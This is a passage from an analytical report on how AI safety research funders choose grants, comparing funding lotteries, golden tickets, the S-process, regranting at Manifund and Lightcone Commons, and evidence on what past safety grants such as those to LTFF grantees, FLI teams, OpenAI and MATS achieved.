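The Freiraum scheme went furthest by holding the draw before any peer review. In 2024, it received 6,033 expressions of interest of up to 1,500 characters and judged 5,792 eligible. It drew 500 and invited those applicants to send full proposals, and 461 did. Reviewers then helped to choose 152 winners. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimated that the whole process cost €4.2 million in people's time, 68% less than the €13.1 million they estimated for reviewing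 full proposals from everyone willing to write one.

Most of that saving probably comes from having fewer full proposals, which a funder can achieve without a lottery. In the earlier comparison of one-stage and two-stage calls for 800 applicants, reviewing short applications first cut total hours by 72%. The German draw also removes the need to read thousands of short applications for merit.

Women's share of Freiraum awards rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% in 2024. But the 2022 round was first come, first served and closed after 600 proposals, which favoured people who could write one quickly. Dropping that rule may explain part of the rise.

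Holding a lottery after review has saved applicants less time than supporters hoped. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, and 75% of those who replied said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent preparing. Applicants still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw. The finding also offers some reassurance to critics who fear that lotteries encourage careless applications.

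The time savings for reviewers are also uncertain. A threshold draw means they don't have to rank applications, but someone still has to read them all. With 70% more applications, the British Academy's assessors would have to spend about 41% less time on each one to keep their total workload the same. Programme directors at the Volkswagen Foundation spent a lot of time drawing up the shortlist because there were so many applications, according to DORA (2025).

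Applicants mostly accept the idea, though their own results affect their views. In New Zealand, 63% of respondents thought a draw was acceptable for Explorer Grants, but only 40% would extend it to other types of grant. Among those who knew their result, 78% of winners approved, compared with 44% of those the panel had turned down.

### Does the research suffer?

The evidence on partial lotteries is thin. The most direct comparison comes from the Volkswagen Foundation, whose jury picked 15 to 20 proposals in each round before the foundation drew the same number at random from all eligible proposals. In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* also reports no difference in the number of patent applications.

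This fits the view that reviewers cannot rank good proposals, but with only 60 projects in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a true gap of 15 percentage points. Publication counts are also a poor guide to whether any of the research was important, and a scheme for risky ideas depends on a few important results.

The British Academy does not yet know how its grants turned out, since each can last two years. The researchers who studied Freiraum were not allowed to read the proposals, but reviewers told them the proposals were about as good as the reviewers had expected. A draw creates a fair comparison group for measuring what a grant achieves, as researchers at HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, showed with the New Zealand scheme.

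After the UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials, its report *A year in metascience (2025)* judged the evidence too weak to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. That seems right about its effect on research quality, but there is better evidence that a lottery changes who applies.

### When an alignment funder should draw lots

A draw is useful only when a funder has more good proposals than it can fund. In 2016 and 2018, New Zealand's panels approved no more applications for Explorer Grants than the council could fund, so every approved applicant got one. Across the seven rounds from 2013 to 2019, the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications and the draw eliminated only 30, so an unconventional researcher was far more likely to be rejected by a panel than by the draw.

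Coefficient Giving is shorter on staff time than on money, so a partial lottery would help it mainly by reducing the time it spends on close cases. The Future Fund could have drawn five winners at random from its roughly 390 borderline applications, but rejecting them all would have saved just as much time. A draw would have been better only if a typical borderline proposal was worth its cost.

That condition fails when good proposals are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 unsolicited proposals, 63 passed the first check and 14 of those were good. If the funder drew 12 winners from the 63, it could expect fewer than three good projects. If it paid for a second independent check instead, about 12 proposals would remain, roughly ten of them good, and it would have almost no need for a lottery.

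Holding the draw before review would be even worse. At Freiraum's odds of about 9%, fewer than two of the 20 good proposals would get through on average, and there would be about a one in six chance that none would. An early draw suits a call in which most applicants have worthwhile proposals.

A draw could be more useful when alignment reviewers disagree about whole approaches, because a funder that ranks proposals by average score will rarely fund one that divides reviewers. The funder could instead enter a proposal in the draw if reviewers from either school of thought consider it worth funding. This would protect minority approaches but also admit more poor proposals, since each would have two chances to pass. Each school should therefore apply a fairly high standard, and the funder should limit how much of its budget it allocates by draw.

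Small grants for new projects are the best candidates for a partial lottery. The four schemes compared above all kept their grants below about half a million dollars. A theorist who loses one draw can try another funder, but an organisation that loses may have to dismiss employees. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* notes that funding gaps could disproportionately harm large research groups, so a funder should probably decide renewals without a draw.

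### Keeping harmful projects out

A threshold draw gives every qualifying project the same chance, whether it is harmful or harmless. If reviewers judge only scientific quality, a harmful project may look excellent. Suppose 20 alignment proposals qualify for six grants, and two of them would do more to speed up dangerous AI than to make it safe. There is a 52% chance that at least one of those two wins a grant.

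The funder should therefore check for harm separately, before the draw, and should not let a high quality score offset a serious risk. It can consult people with no stake in the research, as SFF did when it sought outside opinions on disputed grants. If they cannot agree on the danger, the funder should take the proposal out of the draw and decide on it individually, because a random choice would not resolve their disagreement.

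Under the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), the council still gives final approval to the randomly chosen projects and takes government priorities into account. A veto after the draw can catch a mistake, but it is a poor safeguard because it also lets a funder reject a winner it simply dislikes. Publishing the grounds for a veto in advance would reduce that risk.

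### People who enter more than once

A lottery rewards applicants for submitting several similar proposals, because each eligible one is another chance to win. If five eligible proposals each have an independent 30% chance, the applicant has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of winning at least one grant. In an ordinary competition, the other four would add little if reviewers preferred the best one. AI makes extra proposals quick to write, though each still has to pass review.

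Applicants who submit several proposals lower everyone else's chance of a grant. Suppose 50 people each have one eligible proposal and there are 15 grants, so each has a 30% chance. If ten of them submit five each, there are 90 proposals and the chance for each proposal falls to 17%. Each of the ten now has about a 60% chance of at least one grant, while each of the other 40 has only a 17% chance. Honest applicants would soon learn to submit five as well, and reviewers would have 250 proposals to read.

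Fang and Casadevall would allow each researcher only one application per draw. New Zealand has a similar rule for lead investigators and withdraws any extra applications. A one-application limit could force someone with two good ideas to abandon one, so a funder could instead draw people first and fund one proposal from each winner. Each of the 50 people would then have a 30% chance, however many proposals they had sent in.

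Research groups can evade a limit on applications per person by having five colleagues each lead a version of the same project. Freiraum excluded identical or very similar entries from the same group. Since AI can easily reword a proposal, a funder should compare the ideas and planned work instead of the text, and count close collaborators on one project as a single entrant. It should also confirm that the named leader is a real person who will do the work.

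Re-entering the lottery is less of a problem. Fang and Casadevall would put eligible proposals that lose into the next draw four months later, so applicants wouldn't have to rewrite a sound proposal. But the pool grows if no losing proposals leave it. With 50 new eligible proposals and 15 grants in each draw, the chance of winning falls from 30% in the first draw to 18% in the second and 12.5% in the third. A funder could let each proposal enter two or three draws and ask for a short update before each one, since someone else could solve the problem in four months.

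## Letting one convinced evaluator decide

A lottery gives every proposal in the draw a similar chance, even if one reviewer thinks one of them is the best idea in years. With a golden ticket, that reviewer can get the proposal funded against the panel's view. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer one such "decisive vote" per round since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. Wang reports that the US National Science Foundation proposes trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request.

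Several AI safety funders go further and let individual evaluators direct whole budgets. SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund can all fund a project that only one evaluator supports.

### What a lone supporter might know

The case for golden tickets is that an average score can hide what one reviewer knows. Suppose four reviewers give an alignment proposal 9, 3, 3 and 3 out of ten. Its average of 4.5 puts it behind a dull proposal that got four 5s. But the reviewer who gave it a 9 may be the only one who understood the mathematics.

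If the funder knew that, it should give the expert's score more weight. When reviewers' errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each score by one divided by the variance of that reviewer's errors. If the variance is 1 for the expert and 9 for each of the others, the expert's score should get 75% of the total weight, which raises the proposal's average from 4.5 to 7.5.

A funder rarely knows which reviewer is the expert on a proposal, so golden tickets let reviewers signal this themselves. A reviewer can give high scores to many proposals but has to save a single ticket for the one they feel surest about. The funder may therefore learn something from the ticket that the scores don't show.

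The argument fails if reviewers are about equally reliable. A lone 9 is then most likely too generous, and a golden ticket would fund the proposal on the strength of an error that averaging would have corrected. Reviewers can also be very confident and wrong, especially about an idea that fits their own school of thought.

According to Wang, 53 of the 239 proposals rejected in one Swiss funding call had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line, so they would have been candidates for a golden ticket. Nobody knows how many of those reviewers were right.

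### A test on rejected papers

Wang's study of rejected machine learning papers is the most direct test of the claim so far. He measured support from a single reviewer by the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. A paper with scores of 3, 3 and 8 would rank higher on this measure than one with 4, 5 and 5, although both average 4.7.

He then supposed that the conference had room for 10% more papers each year, and compared several rules for filling the places. He measured outcomes by each paper's citation percentile among all papers submitted the same year, two years after the conference. The table shows how far each rule beat a lottery among the rejected papers.

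| Rule for choosing the extra papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing by average score beat choosing by lone support by 7.75 points. Lone support did about as well as a lottery, to within five points, though Wang chose that margin after seeing preliminary results. When there was room for only 5% more papers, the data were too imprecise to show that lone support and a lottery were equivalent.

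The second row is weak evidence for golden tickets. Picking the papers with the highest single score worked nearly as well as using the average, but a paper that one reviewer loves usually has decent scores from the others too. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the highest score showed no clear advantage. He also paired papers with the same average, year and number of reviewers, where only one had a score high enough for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the difference was 0.17 points, which is consistent with no difference.

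This is fairly good evidence against using an isolated high score as an automatic signal. It is weaker evidence against golden tickets, because no reviewer in the study had one. Wang had to infer conviction from scores, so he could not see whether reviewers knew something their scores didn't reflect. He also could not reproduce the scarcity that makes a ticket meaningful, because the conference gives reviewers a new anonymous name for each paper.

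The papers were finished work in a field with many shared standards. In alignment theory, a lone supporter may be the only panel member from a particular school of thought, which is a better reason to expect that the others have missed something. The mean percentile is also a poor measure of golden tickets, which are meant to find rare, very important work. If a rule picks 100 papers and one is a historic breakthrough instead of an average paper, the mean percentile rises by only half a point.

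### Discretion at real funders

At the US Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), programme directors choose projects themselves after seeing outside reviews. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that the directors tended to prefer proposals that divided reviewers and proposals that reviewers described as creative. According to Wang, this did not noticeably harm the projects' short-term performance.

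That is encouraging for a funder that wants to take more risks, but it doesn't show that the directors chose better than a panel would have. Short-term performance may also be a poor measure of a project's importance. A programme director sees all the proposals and has to build a portfolio from them, whereas a reviewer with a golden ticket may have read only a few.

The Villum Experiment is closer to a pure golden ticket, but nobody has published a comparison of what its decisive votes achieved. Bloch and colleagues (2026) used interviews and surveys to study how its grantees perceived risk. Villum Fonden could use its records to compare the proposals that reviewers rescued with those that narrowly missed funding. But because only the rescued proposals received money, this comparison couldn't separate the reviewer's judgement from the effect of the funding.

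Barnett and colleagues (2018) studied 227 grants from another funder and found no sign that those with more reviewer disagreement earned more citations. But the funder had received 2,063 applications, and those with only one enthusiastic reviewer would mostly have been rejected and so left out of the study.

Wang thinks the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work comes from Azoulay and colleagues' (2011) study of a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. The scheme did not depend on a new way of scoring proposals. An alignment funder might therefore gain more by giving a theorist three years of secure funding than by changing how it chooses whom to fund.

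### The S-process

A golden ticket is an exception to a panel's decision. In the S-process, each evaluator says how they would spend the money, and an algorithm combines the answers without averaging them, so there is no panel decision to override.

The "S" stands for "simulation", because evaluators and funders can see which grants would result from different ways of delegating the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) asks each evaluator, or "recommender", for a marginal value function for each application, which gives the value of the next dollar based on what the project has already received. For example, a recommender might rate a theorist's first $50,000 at 10, a training programme's first $50,000 at 7, and the theorist's next $50,000 at 4. The algorithm would spend the recommender's money in that order. It takes turns between recommenders until their budgets run out.

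Lightcone Commons uses much the same process but lets many funders take part. Habryka describes it in *Lightcone Commons*:

1. Each evaluator writes a funding order, which is the order in which they would give out money if they were the only funder.
2. Each funder writes one too, and can include evaluators in it as well as projects. A funder might give Alice's recommendations the first $2 million, then divide further money between Alice and Bob.
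3. If several people want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets.
4. Funders look at the resulting grants and can change their minds. If one does, the others get a chance to respond.
5. When everyone approves, they have two months to pay. Lightcone Commons bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds.

Suppose one funder is giving away $10 million and another $5 million. The first wants to support a project up to $150,000, and the second up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first funder pays about $66,700 and the second about $33,300. The first funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of about $116,700.

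A 5% fee is normally added to the grant, with 2% going to the evaluators who recommended it and 3% to the platform. If both funders had relied on evaluators, the fees on this $150,000 grant would have been $3,000 for the evaluators and $4,500 for the platform.

Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes the problem that splitting costs is meant to solve. Investors want to be early because early investors get a larger share of the company, but donors would often rather be late. If someone else pays for the obvious projects, donors can spend their own money on things that only they care about.

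The same rule makes it expensive for an evaluator to support a project alone. Suppose one evaluator controls $1 million and another controls $3 million. If both want to give a project $100,000, the first pays only $25,000. If only the first wants to fund it, that evaluator pays the full $100,000 and may have to withhold money from three similar projects that both support. The holder of a golden ticket gives up only the chance to use it on another project, so the S-process is probably a better test of conviction.

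It also tempts evaluators to leave popular projects off their lists and let others pay. The main protection is that everyone on the platform can see each evaluator's funding order by default, so a strange omission would be fairly easy to spot. A popular project ranked a little too low would be harder to notice.

Funding orders also work well when the budget is uncertain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million across the three tracks of its 2026 main round, but the final recommendations came to about $64 million. A recommender with a long enough list can allocate the extra money by going further down it, whereas a panel that had approved a fixed number of grants would have to meet again.

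### Getting in with one supporter

An application to SFF usually needs a speculation grant before the fund's recommenders have to consider it. SFF gives budgets to trusted people called speculators, who are chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. Any speculator can approve an early grant. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months.

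One speculator's support is therefore enough to get a proposal in front of the recommenders. Recommenders can add an application that no speculator backed, but the fund says this is rare, and more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. An outsider with a strange theory needs one of a few dozen speculators to notice it, but doesn't have to win over a whole committee. Before applying, independent researchers also need an agreement with a charity that will receive the money for them.

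Lightcone Commons dropped the speculation-grant requirement and provides this charity sponsorship itself. Its evaluators don't have to attend meetings or review every application, and they can recommend people who never applied. A specialist in agent foundations could therefore concentrate on the 20 applications in that area, but a proposal that no evaluator feels competent to judge may get no serious attention.

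The platform expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours each round. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours, while one who wants to choose projects directly should allow about 50. The process saves funders' time largely by having them decide whose judgement to trust instead of which projects are good. This may be easier for a busy donor who knows little about alignment, but it is also easier to do on reputation alone.

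Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, less than the $45 million forecast in Manifund's later list of funders. By November, Lightcone Commons had announced that participants had decided the round's grants. Successful applicants were due to be paid within about a month of the decision, so the research has barely started. The first round can show that funders will use the system, but it will take years to learn whether the evaluators they trusted had good judgement.

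### Immediate grants and who pays for them

A project that can't wait for the next round can ask a direct grantor, someone a funder has given a budget for immediate grants. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka eventually wants most successful applicants to get at least some money within one or two weeks of applying.

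The refund gives direct grantors a reason to be careful, because they don't get back what they spend on a grant that nobody else likes. But it rewards them for predicting other evaluators' opinions rather than for being right. Suppose two grantors each start with $100,000 and spend their whole budget between rounds. If the rounds endorse 90% of the first grantor's spending and 30% of the second's, the first still has about $73,000 after three rounds and the second has $2,700. The second grantor may have terrible judgement, or may have found excellent theorists whom the others don't understand yet.

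Lightcone Commons encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose past grants turn out very well, and to refund part of a grant that fell just short. This should help empirical projects that produce results quickly. A theory of agency is unlikely to show results within three months, so a funder that wants to support such work should agree not to judge the grantor by refunds alone.

### Regranting at Manifund

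Manifund's system is simpler and uses no algorithm. Richardson reports in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Manifund's regrantors have budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. They recommend grants, and Manifund reviews the recommendations and sends the money, according to a copy of its regranting page on Longterm Wiki.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. The average grant is about $15,000, enough to pay for a few months of one person's time. By contrast, Longview Philanthropy rarely considers grants below $200,000, according to *Manifund 2025 Regrants*. Aidan O'Gara, a Longview grantmaker, also has a Manifund budget, which he can use for small grants and for projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

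Manifund mostly avoids inviting existing grantmakers, though O'Gara is an exception. People who already advise donors could probably get their favourite projects funded anyway, so giving them a budget would change less. *Who we'd like as regrantors* says that Manifund also wants people who extend its network to other fields, countries and age groups, and that its list of candidates needs more of them. Habryka is on that list too.

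The best example in alignment theory is Timaeus, a research group whose members later helped to found Resolution. Manifund's regrantors were its first funders, according to Richardson, though not its largest. A first grant can matter more than its size suggests, because a cautious funder can more easily assess a group that has a few months' work to show.

Regrantors do not always act alone or first. Three of them gave $335,000 to Apollo Research in late 2023, but *Regranting in 2026* acknowledges that Apollo had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. That may have been a good grant, but it provides little evidence about whether individuals can spot what institutions miss.

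### Friends, fees and anonymous judges

A panel member with a conflict of interest can leave the room while the others decide, but a regrantor with a conflict may be the only person deciding. In a small field, the conflict may be that the regrantor and the applicant are friends.

*What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, November 2026) asked what had gone wrong at the Future Fund. Young had heard that groups of friends had started performing for regrantors, and at least one story of a regrantor who funded people they found attractive. These anecdotes are second-hand and don't show how common such behaviour was, but they do show why a regrantor's private reasons matter more than a panel member's.

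The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private so that people wouldn't behave differently around them. Austin Chen of Manifund replied to Young that he respected this decision but thought it might not have worked. Manifund names its regrantors. Naming them invites lobbying, but it also lets outsiders notice when money goes to a regrantor's housemate and tells newcomers whom to contact.

SFF and Lightcone Commons allow some anonymity. Three of the 12 recommenders in SFF's 2025 round chose not to reveal their names, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Anonymous recommenders can reject a friend's project without harming the friendship. But applicants and the public can't check them for conflicts of interest, so the funder has to do it.

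Having many evaluators doesn't guarantee many points of view. Nate Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz were both SFF recommenders in 2025, and Habryka announced both as evaluators for Lightcone Commons' first round, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI. They disagree about many things, and a researcher whose ideas confuse most computer science professors may be glad to have them as judges. But a researcher whom they all dismiss could lose support from both funders. Someone can become an evaluator at Lightcone Commons only if a funder brings them in or Habryka, who is also an evaluator, picks them.

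Pay creates another possible conflict. An evaluator who directs $2 million on Lightcone Commons earns $40,000, regardless of what the grants achieve. This lets good people spend substantial time on the work, but it also rewards them for persuading funders. Manifund launched its programme without settling the question of pay. In the comments on *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, one reader suggested letting regrantors ask for about 5%, because some might otherwise be unable to take part.

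Young suggested prediction markets on whether an evaluator would fail to declare an important conflict of interest, and wanted to fund journalists to investigate the funders themselves. An easier first step would be to make every evaluator disclose any friendship, shared housing, romantic relationship or job that connects them to an applicant, and to require someone without such a tie to approve the grant. This would delay the evaluator by a day or two, which is short compared with the months a grant might otherwise take.

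Chen thought the larger mistakes in 2022 were the good grants that nobody made. If he is right, a funder shouldn't respond to a few embarrassing cases by returning every decision to a committee.

### When one optimist is enough

The more people who can fund a project alone, the more likely it is that at least one of them will make a serious mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten careful, well-meaning evaluators consider a project that would do more harm than good. Nine see the danger and decline, but the tenth, who is the most optimistic, funds it.

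A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose ten evaluators judge a good project worth +1 and a harmful one worth −1. Each evaluator's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so each has a 16% chance of mistaking the harmful project for a good one. The table gives each project's chance of being funded. The last column is for a different kind of good project, which only one evaluator understands and which looks just like the harmful one to the other nine.

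| Rule | Harmful project | Good project that all can judge | Good project that one understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate is above zero | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| One supporter is enough | 82% | nearly 100% | 97% |
| Two supporters are enough | 49% | nearly 100% | 73% |
| One supporter is enough, with a higher bar | 16% | 99.8% | 54% |
| Any evaluator can veto | nearly 0% | 18% | nearly 0% |

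Averaging evaluators' scores is by far the best rule for projects that everyone can judge, which fits Wang's results. But it almost never funds the good project that only one person understands. Letting one supporter decide gets that project funded, but also funds the harmful project four times out of five.

A veto stops the harmful project but otherwise works badly, because one pessimist among ten can block almost anything. This supports Lightcone Commons' decision not to let participants block one another's grants, although Habryka can still refuse to process a payment through the platform's own charity or company. SFF's outside panel on disputed grants was a milder safeguard, since its opinions weren't binding.

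In the fourth row, one supporter can still decide, but only if their estimate is above 1.1 instead of zero. The higher threshold allows for the chance that evaluators like a project because they have overestimated it. It brings the risk of funding the harmful project back to about what it would be with a single evaluator, and it gives the misunderstood project a reasonable chance, which the average does not.

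In some ways, the curse is weaker in practice than in the model. Real evaluators share information and blind spots, so the mistakes of ten evaluators aren't independent, and most proposals won't get a careful look from all ten. However, the problem also extends across funders. Applicants whose dangerous project SFF turns down can apply to Manifund, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient Giving, and only one needs to say yes.

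The risk of letting one convinced evaluator decide depends on the project. One informed supporter should usually be enough to fund a strange theory of agency, which does little harm if it fails. If a project might speed up dangerous AI, the supporter should first find out who else has declined it and why, then answer the strongest objection in writing. Funders can make this possible by telling one another when they reject a project as harmful, and why. They should not share ordinary doubts about quality, because the next evaluator may then reject an unusual idea only because the others did.

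## What past safety grants achieved

The best way to compare rules for choosing grants is to look at what the grants achieve. Little of the evidence on what AI safety grants achieved is public, and most of what is public comes from the funders or grantees themselves.

The most systematic review is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, from 2021. It covers two rounds, in November 2018 and April 2019, when the Long-Term Future Fund was starting to make many small, speculative grants. Sempere searched Google and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, for traces of each project, and sorted 23 grants into five classes:

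| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere worked mostly alone, contacted few grantees, and left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest. The review puts the success rate at 30% to 40%, although 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six projects with unknown outcomes all went well, the figure would be 74%. Some of them may have, because follow-ups showed that a few grantees with no visible results had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. This is a serious problem when judging theorists, who may have only notes to show after two years.

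The classes also don't measure how much good each grant did. One of the 23 could have been worth more than all the others combined, and a funder looking for rare, very successful grants would care mainly about that one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, received $39,000, and the average audience for his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere counted this as more successful than expected, but could not tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

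Apart from Miles and one other example, the individual evaluations are private. Sempere showed them to some of the fund's managers but worried that publishing them would hurt people who had taken risky bets in good faith, especially if a verdict was wrong. That is a decent reason, but it means outsiders can't check the verdicts. Sempere also observed that people who had already done similar work did much better. This may be evidence in favour of using track records, or experienced people may leave more traces for a web search to find.

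### The fund's own reports

The Long-Term Future Fund's later reports list more grants but describe fewer results. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% of those that passed an initial screening. It left 52 grants out of the public report at the grantees' request.

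These numbers measure the fund's activity. The longer write-ups mostly explain why a fund manager recommended a grant, and that manager usually wrote them. For example, Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 for two years' work on a mathematical theory of alignment. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged little with the core of the theory and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. The write-up links to the resulting blog posts. An evaluator who can't judge a theory before the grant will often be no better able to judge it afterwards.

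Habryka thought the fund's grants to Alexander Turner were probably among its best in recent years, because the work had produced more insight than he expected. He was judging his own recommendations, but his praise is more convincing because he had long disagreed with the direction of Turner's alignment research.

A grantmaker's view of a grant can also change even when the project goes as well as expected. Linchuan Zhang felt very good about a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold, a prediction-market website, but by June 2023 had become more confused about its value. Manifold was doing about as well as Zhang had hoped or slightly better. But money had become scarcer after FTX collapsed, so the same $200,000 could have paid for something more valuable. According to Bergal and colleagues, the fund's new standard would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants.

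Failed grants are rarely discussed publicly unless someone investigates them. *Review of Past Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about why an AI might resist being switched off. The grant's main evaluator replied that the developer didn't seem to have done much with the money, which made the grant bad in retrospect, but that early-stage projects usually turn out this way.

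In the same discussion, a fund manager said that grantees submit progress reports every six months, so the fund has much of the information needed for a better review than an outsider could do from web searches. Commenters suggested spending 2% to 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation. Two per cent of the $12.16 million would have been about $740 per grant, perhaps enough for one day's work on each.

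The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers retired the name because they saw its track record as mostly a result of particular people's judgement. If they are right, donors could use a thorough review of the old grants to decide which of those people to trust, but would learn little from it about small grants in general.

### What would have happened anyway

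A project with excellent results might have achieved them without its grant. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

One of the few public attempts to estimate what safety grants achieved concerns an open call by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. In July 2015, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams from almost 300 proposals. The teams were to share about $7 million over three years, mostly from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 and published an assessment after a year and a half.

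Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assesses the grant by the projects that would have gone unfunded without it, rather than by a proportional share of the 43 peer-reviewed papers grantees had produced by then. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Based on their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Even this may overstate the grant's effect, because the institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by giving the other projects less.

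Open Philanthropy also thought that eight of the grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. It had become more worried, too, about wasting money on academics who might describe a project as AI safety and then carry on with what they were already doing. Counting papers would make such a grant look successful.

The assessment was not independent, because Daniel Dewey, one of its main contributors, had helped the institute run the call before joining Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. It mostly avoids naming projects, to avoid damaging reputations, and it came too early to cover the final results. Howie Lempel, the other main contributor, thought the benefits were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the considerable time he had spent.

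Part of the case for Open Philanthropy's involvement was that Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers and now head of Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that his presence had helped, but they are evidence only that other reviewers came to agree with him, not that the research was good.

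### The grant to OpenAI

A much larger grant from the same funder is still in dispute. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with another board member. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

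Critics say the grant supported a company that has sped up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed without it, and that Karnofsky used his board seat to make its leaders spend more time on safety. To settle this, someone would have to know what the board would have done with another person in that seat, and much of what boards discuss is private. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it planned an in-depth review after the three years, but it doesn't seem to have published one. An outside review would have been more convincing anyway, because Karnofsky had close personal ties to OpenAI staff, which Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time.

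The grant was about two and a half times as large as the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grants combined. Any estimate of the total effect of early safety funding therefore depends heavily on this one grant, and people disagree about whether its effect was positive or negative.

### Careers after MATS

It is easier to count jobs than to value research. MATS trains people who are new to AI safety research by pairing them with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy gave the programme that became MATS its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was some students' side project, and Coefficient Giving now presents it as an example of an early bet that paid off. (Its chief executive disclosed that his wife works there.)

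In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. The share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS has since stated that 80% of everyone who graduated before 2025 works on AI safety or security, which suggests that the survey's figure was close.

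Neither number measures the programme's counterfactual impact. People who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and those it accepts are probably the applicants most likely to find a job in the field without it. In the survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" could mean almost any likelihood. One respondent said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

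Thirty per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The programme's mentoring may still have changed their careers.

An unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni treats the answers as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply. A companion analysis of admissions data from MATS (2026) offers rarer evidence, on whether selection predicts performance in AI safety. Information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts. A coding test helped predict who got in, but among those admitted, its scores had almost no relationship with the ratings.

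The analysis therefore recommends dropping the test, but its evidence has the same weakness as the NIH studies, since mentors rated only the people who got in. The mentors had also often picked those people themselves.

### Following up the ACX grantees

In 2025 Scott Alexander asked the recipients of 73 ACX Grants, from rounds in 2021 and 2024, how their projects had gone. The grants totaled about $3 million, and few were for AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* mostly quotes the grantees' accounts, with comments from Alexander. Seventeen grantees sent nothing this time, and he looked up what he could about some of them.

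A few of the stories involve AI safety. Someone who got help to interview for a professorship now leads AI safety research at a university. A team that had planned software for checking drug-trial designs switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. The drug-trial project never reached its goal, but an alignment funder might be delighted with the switch. Whether the grant succeeded depends on whether it had to achieve what the applicant promised.

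Alexander was disappointed to find that people with obvious credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. He also wondered whether the people with credentials needed his money. One of his best grantees, an animal welfare group, already had funding from Open Philanthropy, though it seemed to need more. A funder who only counts successes will come to favour grantees like this, some of which would have succeeded with someone else's money.

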